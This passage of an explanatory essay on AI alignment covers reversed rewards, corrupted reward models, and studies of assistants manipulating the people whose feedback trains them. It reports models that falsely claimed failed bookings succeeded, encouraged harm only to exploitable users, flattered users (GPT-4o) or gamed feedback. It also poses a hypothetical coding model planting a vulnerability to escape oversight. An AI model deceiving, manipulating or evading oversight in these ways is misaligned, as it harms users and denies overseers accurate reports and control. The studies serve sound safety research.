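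However, the wrong-answer reward wasn't a true reversal. Shao and colleagues had the model answer each training problem many times, kept the problems where its most common answer was wrong, and rewarded it for giving that answer. They suggest that many of these answers were close to the right ones, so the reward still encouraged mostly sound reasoning. The model also had to produce a definite answer to earn any reward.

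In their February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to a bias in the training algorithm. The algorithm limits how much each step can change the model, which tends to strengthen the model's existing habits. This model often wrote its reasoning as computer code, which was associated with better answers, and random rewards made it do this more often. Llama and OLMo models, which lacked a similarly useful habit, mostly gained little from spurious rewards or got worse.

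*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a real reversal, in which a correct answer earns 0 and a wrong one earns 1. Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen had memorised the standard test. When they showed Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. It never did so on a newer test. They then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen. On these, correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's results, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and reversed rewards made its performance collapse. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the surprising gains to memorisation, and tries to locate the parts of the model responsible.

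So the evidence that a reversed reward can do good is much weaker than it first appears. The arithmetic models did get worse at arithmetic, but a sum has countless wrong answers, and none of them is the one people would hate most. Reversing the reward for arithmetic therefore makes a model fail at sums rather than skilfully pursue harm.

An informal experiment in 2026 reversed the content of training documents instead of the reward. Its author took invented documents that the UK AI Security Institute had used, which were about cheating on coding tests, and added warnings to the beginning and end of each one that its content was false. A model trained on these documents still learned about the cheats. When it was later trained on flawed coding problems, it cheated about as readily as a model trained on the originals, though both mostly wrote the expected test results into their code instead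 of using the cheats from the documents.

Before that later training, the average rate of misaligned behaviour was 2.3% for the untrained model, 6.2% and 14.2% in two runs with the original documents, and 14.7% and 7.3% in two runs with the warnings. With so few runs, the differences between the two sets of documents may be due to chance, but the warnings clearly didn't teach the model the opposite lesson. Adding "not" to a training document can have almost no effect, unlike adding a minus sign to a reward, which changes every score the model receives.

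### Whether anyone would notice in time

A fully reversed goal should be easy to spot. In an online discussion of the GPT-2 bug, one participant with experience of training such systems estimated a less than one-in-a-million chance that a system trained from scratch on a reversed objective would kill everyone before anyone noticed. Most systems trained this way fail to learn, as this person had found many times. If one did learn something alarming, its developers would switch it off while it was still weak. It couldn't hide the error because it wouldn't yet have the skills to deceive them.

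Another participant had put the risk at very roughly 1 in 3,000 and lowered it about tenfold after hearing this argument. They still worried that a future system might learn faster than expected, that its developers might be negligent, or that bad luck might hide the error. The first participant accepted that the bug would be more plausible if developers gave a written goal to an already highly capable system, but doubted that anyone would build AI that way.

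The argument from weak systems is somewhat less convincing now than it was then. Developers now usually start with a model that has already learned a lot from human writing, then train it with rewards. GPT-2 already wrote fluent English before it was trained on the reversed reward, which is partly why it produced something worse than gibberish. A much more capable model would start with many more skills. Still, a few rounds of training are unlikely to turn it into a skilled deceiver, and anyone who read its output would probably see that something was wrong, since OpenAI's researchers missed the problem with GPT-2 only because nobody was watching.

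Partial reversals are harder to spot. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) further trained two leading reward models on 1,000 pairs of answers from a single field, medicine or finance, labelling the harmful advice in each pair as the better answer. They then tested the models on other fields, including law, home safety and relationships. One of the models had never preferred the harmful answer before, but it did in 86% of these cases after training on the medical pairs and in 97% after training on the financial pairs.

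The model's overall score on a standard test for reward models fell by only about 5 points, from 83.8. The reduced score was still higher than the other reward model's original score, so a developer who compared only overall scores might have chosen the corrupted model. Its score on the safety part of the test fell by 11 points after the medical training but was still 85.3.

The reversal was incomplete. On open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, the corrupted reward model scored the harmful answer higher in only 17% or 37% of cases, depending on the training. Puri and Prakash also trained ordinary language models on the same pairs, and their preferences shifted less. But an error in one reward model can spread to every assistant trained with it.

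Simple checks would catch many of these errors. Tomasik suggests having independent teams write the same goal and comparing the results. Developers could also test each reward model on pairs of good and harmful answers from many fields before using it. The corrupted model would have failed this test in almost every field, even though its overall score looked normal.

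## Incentives to manipulate the people deferred to

An agent that defers to people may gain by changing what they want or say, even if its goal has the right sign and its model of them is accurate. An agent with a fixed target has a reason to manipulate people only if they might interfere with it. An agent whose score depends on people's preferences or approval can also raise its score by changing what people prefer or approve of.

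### Three heating assistants on a cold day

Suppose Alice prefers 20 degrees, but on a very cold day her radiator can only reach 18. Her assistant knows two tricks, and each takes 5 points of effort. It can persuade her that cooler rooms are healthier, so that she really comes to prefer 18. It can also make the thermometer falsely read 20. The table gives the assistant's score over ten hours under three different goals.

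| What the assistant's score depends on | Do nothing | Change her preference | Fake the display |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed target of 20 | −40 | −45 | −45 |
| Her real preference | −40 | −5 | −45 |
| Her rating, which she bases on the display | −40 | −5 | −5 |

With the fixed target, the assistant does nothing, because neither trick warms the room. If the score depends on her real preference, as in an assistance game, the assistant no longer gains from faking the display, but it still gains from the other trick.

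The assistant with the fixed target isn't always honest. Suppose Alice would give up on the radiator after an hour and switch it off, and the room would then fall to 10 degrees. The assistant would lose 4 points in the first hour and 100 in each of the other nine, or 904 in total. If either trick kept her from touching the switch, it would lose only 45.

Dragan describes a similar case with more at stake. A coding model learns from feedback to get its changes deployed, which isn't quite what people want from it. Once people stop checking every change, its best plan is to plant a vulnerability that lets it deploy code without oversight. Dragan argues that a model would hide its actions only if it knew that people disapproved of them, and she expects capable models to know this. A model's better knowledge of what people want therefore doesn't protect them if training rewards something else.

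### Learning that the agent can steer

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied agents that learn their reward function while they are already acting on it. They describe a learning process as a rule that gives each reward function R a probability after every possible history h of actions and observations. The agent maximises

E[ Σ P(R given h) × R(h) ]

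Suppose a rule uses the history of events to judge which reward function is right for an agent. The agent can get a high score by doing well on whichever reward function turns out to be right. It can also steer towards a history that leads the rule to favour a reward function that is easy to score well on.

A learning process is *riggable* if the agent's choice of policy can change the reward function that it ends up with on average. It is *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts that the agent can discover but not alter. In symbols,

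P(R given h) = Σ P(R given μ) × P(μ given h)

where μ is a possible environment. The history then matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in.

In the paper's example, a child will become a banker or a doctor, depending on what a parent says. A banker's career is worth 10 and a doctor's is worth 1. If the parents always agree, the process is uninfluenceable, because the child learns the same fact from either of them. But if the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can determine the career by choosing whom to ask.

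Now suppose that asking the mother costs 1 point.

| Whom the child asks | Score if banker is right | Score if doctor is right | What the child learns | Score the child gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 9 | 0 | Banker | 9 |
| Father | 10 | 1 | Doctor | 1 |

Asking the mother is 1 point worse whichever career is right. The child asks her anyway, accepting a guaranteed loss to become a banker. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice. For every riggable process, some reassignment of the reward functions would lead the agent to make one.

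An unriggable process can still go wrong if it is influenceable. In another example, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent scores if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it scores if its opponent wins. With or without the swap, there is a 50% chance that it will want white to win, so the process is unriggable. But the agent makes the swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

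An agent may also avoid learning what people want from it. Armstrong and colleagues trained a robot in a small grid, where it could fetch money (worth 10 to a banker) or a stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor). Each step lowered its score by 0.1. Until the robot asked a parent which career to pursue, its score gave the two careers equal weight. When both parents would have said "doctor", the robot learned to fetch the money without asking, which gave it a score of 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. By the standard its parents would have set, that was worth −0.1, while fetching the stethoscope would have been worth 0.9.

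In the off-switch game, Rob has a reason to ask Alice about the hotel because her answer reveals the booking's value but can't change it. The robot in the grid avoids asking because the answer would change its score. The formal assistance game rules out this behavior because the human's preferences, θ, are fixed, which makes the learning process uninfluenceable. But outside the model, an assistant can help change what people want.

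### Preferences that the agent can change

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, built a model in which each action can change both the state of the world and θ, which represents everything that affects how a person evaluates events, including beliefs and emotions. The same person can give the same event different scores at different times, so designers have to decide which scores count.

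In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. At first Bob scores each theory at −100, but seeing one makes him a believer, and he then scores each at 100. Suppose doing nothing scores 0 and the system adds up the scores Bob gives in each round. Ten rounds of conspiracy theories then score −100 + 9 × 100 = 800. By Bob's original preferences, the same ten rounds score −1,000.

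Two rounds would only break even, so a system that never planned more than two rounds ahead would gain nothing by converting Bob. But short planning encourages other kinds of influence. Clickbait gets more clicks today but loses the user's trust later, and a system that plans only one step ahead ignores that loss. Planning further ahead removes that incentive but adds others. Carroll and colleagues prove, for a simple class of cases, that a system with a long enough horizon will change a person's preferences whenever the new ones allow a higher long-run average score.

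They then compare eight objectives that designers might choose.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final | The person's at the end | Gives the system free rein to change people first |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Locks old preferences in, and can still reward influence |
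| Natural shifts | The one the person would have had without the system | Gives no credit for helping people improve on it, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained | The person's at each moment, but the system mustn't alter how it develops | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | The person's now, ignoring the future | Makes the system less capable, and can still reward clickbait |
| Privileged | One that the designers consider correct | Someone has to choose it, and it can still reward influence |
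| ParetoUD | Every one that the person could come to have | Often permits only inaction |

Each of the eight objectives in the table either can reward influence that people wouldn't want or is so cautious that the system is often useless. Carroll and colleagues compare recommender systems to the first row, because those systems count clicks as they happen. They compare the usual training of chatbots to the second row, because raters judge a response after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

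These toy examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. The mathematics also doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. If the system were teaching Bob to swim, and he hated the first lesson but loved the rest, the numbers could be the same.

### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a language model would learn to exploit people's feedback. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play its users. They repeatedly trained the model on the conversations that these simulated users rated especially highly or poorly, then collected new conversations with the updated model. The conversations covered therapy, travel bookings, risky decisions and politics.

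In the booking conversations, the model's booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad feedback if the model mentioned the error, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In the therapy conversations, it learned to encourage theft, violence and drug use when users wanted it to. These harmful behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

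In those tests every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy, so the researchers repeated the therapy test with mostly sensible users. Even when only 2% were exploitable, the model learned to recognise them from their background and gave harmful encouragement only to them. A developer who checked 50 of these conversations at random would have about a 36% chance of finding none with an exploitable user.

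The obvious remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, did little to change the model's behaviour in therapy conversations, though it improved scores on standard safety tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from lying, but the model learned to talk users out of their trips instead, which is harder to detect.

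The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble, and no real people took part. The results show what training on exploitable feedback can teach a model but not how many real users give such feedback, although the 2% result suggests that few need to.

The model in these experiments could see which users were easy to exploit. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied a model that couldn't. They used simulated users to train a 7-billion-parameter model to be an empathetic listener. They varied the share of these users who privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, from 0 to 50%. They then tested the model on 1,000 Reddit posts by people asking whether they were at fault. Reddit users had judged that half of these people were.

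Before training, the model sided with 34% of the authors who were at fault. Each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of validation-seekers in training raised that rate by 3 to 4 points. The model could still distinguish authors who were at fault from those who weren't as well as before, but it sided with both more readily. Among authors at fault, the rate rose almost as much for those who asked the model to tell them if they were wrong (11 points) as for those who made no such request (13 points).

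When the simulated users stated their goals during training, the model mostly learned to side with the validation-seekers and became stricter with everyone else. A model that can see users' preferences can therefore target the people who reward flattery, while one that can't see them learns to flatter everyone a little. The model trained without validation-seekers stayed close to its original 34%, so developers can reduce the problem by checking whose reactions they train on.

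### GPT-4o and other models with real users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

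Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests and users in a small trial liked it, but some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. None of OpenAI's release checks tested specifically for sycophancy, and it released the model because of the users' response. OpenAI had also used users' approval to train the model, so the trial was a poor check on whether the model had learned to please people too much. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night and started to restore the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

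OpenAI's published guidelines for its models already had a section against sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the model "so clearly has different goals than they want for it". OpenAI changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed. The episode also doesn't show that the model planned to influence anyone, but training that strengthens whatever earns approval can make a model manipulative without any plan.

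OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account of the same episode, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and says OpenAI will give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. If Carroll and colleagues are right, this would discourage flattery that users later regret, but it could also reward the model more for changing users' preferences slowly. OpenAI also now intends to block a release over behaviour problems even when users' ratings are good, which avoids this difficulty.

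Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) measured the effect of user approval more directly. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, they trained a Llama model to earn the heart emoji that users of the Meta AI chatbot can leave on a reply. They compared three versions with real users, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts in training | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
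|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye, sometimes when the conversation had just begun. This is closer to reward hacking than to manipulation. But the model also became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where users may be especially open to influence.

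In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations were severe cases of the most common type, distorted beliefs. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. Training on these ratings would therefore tend to reward responses that could distort users' beliefs, values or actions. A preference model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless responses didn't reliably discourage them either.

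Some of these users may have wanted to hand over a decision, which people can do for good reasons. But their later reactions weren't a reliable guide to harm. Some users who had sent messages written by Claude regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me", but most of those who had adopted and acted on false beliefs expressed no regret. An objective based on users' final evaluations would have counted those false beliefs as a success.

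Not all sycophancy comes from training on approval. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models after each stage of training. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. These results don't conflict with Williams and Zhang's, because these models learned from fixed sets of compared answers, while Williams and Zhang trained theirs on users' reactions to the models' own replies. But they suggest that a model would still be sycophantic if its developer stopped using approval altogether.

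Making models more capable doesn't seem to solve the problem either. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gives Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash an average sycophancy score of 1.43 and the much more capable Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview 1.42. A direct instruction had a larger effect, lowering the average score from 2.21 with no safeguard to 1.16. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, a request for honesty had little effect even before training, so developers can't assume instructions will work equally well on every model.

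### Fixing preferences as of a date

Designers could remove the gain from changing people's preferences by telling the agent to satisfy the ones they had on a particular date. If Alice preferred 20 degrees on 1 January, the assistant's goal becomes U = −(T − 20)², the same as that of the heater with a fixed target. The assistant gains nothing by persuading Alice to like 18, but only because its score no longer depends on what she wants now. If a fever makes her want 23 and she reaches for the dial, raising the temperature would lower the assistant's score, so it has the same reason to mislead her as any other agent with a fixed target.

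An assistant that isn't sure what she wanted on 1 January still has a reason to ask, but only until it knows the answer.

The date on which the designers fix Bob's preferences also matters. If he is already a conspiracy theorist by then, the system will keep him one and draw him back in if he loses interest. Updating the date every month might not help, because each month Bob would confirm that he wants more of the same.

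A system that optimizes for a person's fixed preferences can even be rewarded for changing that person. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life. A system that follows his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he rates every step at −10.

### Asking what people would have wanted without the agent

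Armstrong and colleagues suggest a different fix. In their example, an agent that maximises "the reward that someone will write in this envelope in an hour" can write the note itself. Designers could instead refer to the reward that someone would have written if they had never switched the agent on. The agent can still forge a note, but it learns nothing from the forgery about what the person would have written had it stayed off. In principle, this method can make any learning process uninfluenceable.

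An assistant could instead defer to what people would want if it had never influenced them. Unlike deferring to what they wanted on a fixed date, this allows their preferences to change. If Alice has a fever and wants a warmer room, the assistant turns the heating up to 23°C, because she would have caught the fever without it. But suppose the assistant detects a carbon monoxide leak from the boiler and warns her, and she orders it to turn off the heating. Without the assistant, she would never have known about the leak or given the order, so under this rule the assistant would ignore her.

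| Instructions the assistant follows | Fever makes her ask for 23 | The assistant talks her into asking for 18 | The assistant's warning makes her ask for no heating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her current ones | Obeys | Obeys | Obeys |
| Those she gave on 1 January | Ignores her | Ignores her | Ignores her |
| Those she would have given without it | Obeys | Ignores her | Ignores her |

None of these rules distinguishes the warning from the sales talk, because the assistant caused both changes of mind. Designers could have the assistant follow Alice's deeper preferences, such as staying alive, and treat the leak as new information about how to satisfy them. They would then have to specify the boundary between her beliefs and her preferences, and they could get that wrong.

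This repair also makes the agent harder to correct. People usually object to something the agent has done, and they would have had nothing to object to if they had never switched it on. An objection still counts if it reveals something they would have wanted anyway, such as a quiet room. But the agent has to decide which objections qualify using its own model of what people would have wanted, and nobody can check that model against a world where the agent never ran. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge the conflict, writing that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while it runs.

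### Forbidding influence

Designers could also let the agent follow people's current preferences but forbid it to influence them. In Carroll and colleagues' version of this rule, preferences must develop exactly as they would have if the agent had done nothing. The rule prevents the assistant from talking Alice into 18 degrees, but it could also prevent the assistant from warning her about the leak, since θ includes her beliefs. In most of the paper's examples, the only plan that satisfies the rule is to do nothing.

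ParetoUD, the last objective in the comparison, is less strict. It allows influence as long as every set of preferences the person could come to have rates the agent's plan at least as highly as inaction. The warning would probably pass, because Alice would rather be alive whatever temperature she likes. The conspiracy theories fail, because Bob's original preferences rate them below inaction. The swimming lessons example uses the same numbers, so the lessons fail too, even though he would be glad of them later.

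Max Harms proposes an agent whose only goal includes not manipulating its principal. This proposal also depends on a workable line between manipulation and acceptable influence. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) doubt that anyone can draw that line by looking for preferences that AI hasn't touched. They cite decades of research suggesting that people form many preferences while they are choosing or answering questions. For example, people are more likely to favour a medical treatment if they hear how many patients survive than if they hear how many die. Even an assistant that only asks Alice what she wants may affect her answer by how it phrases the question.

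Kanwal and Tran want designers to limit AI systems to preference changes that people endorse on reflection and that rest on accurate beliefs. This would allow the warning and the swimming lessons. But designers would have to define reflection and accuracy well enough for an agent to follow, and they could make mistakes in those definitions too. People could correct the mistakes only if designers let them revise the definitions, and then the agent may gain by influencing the revisions.
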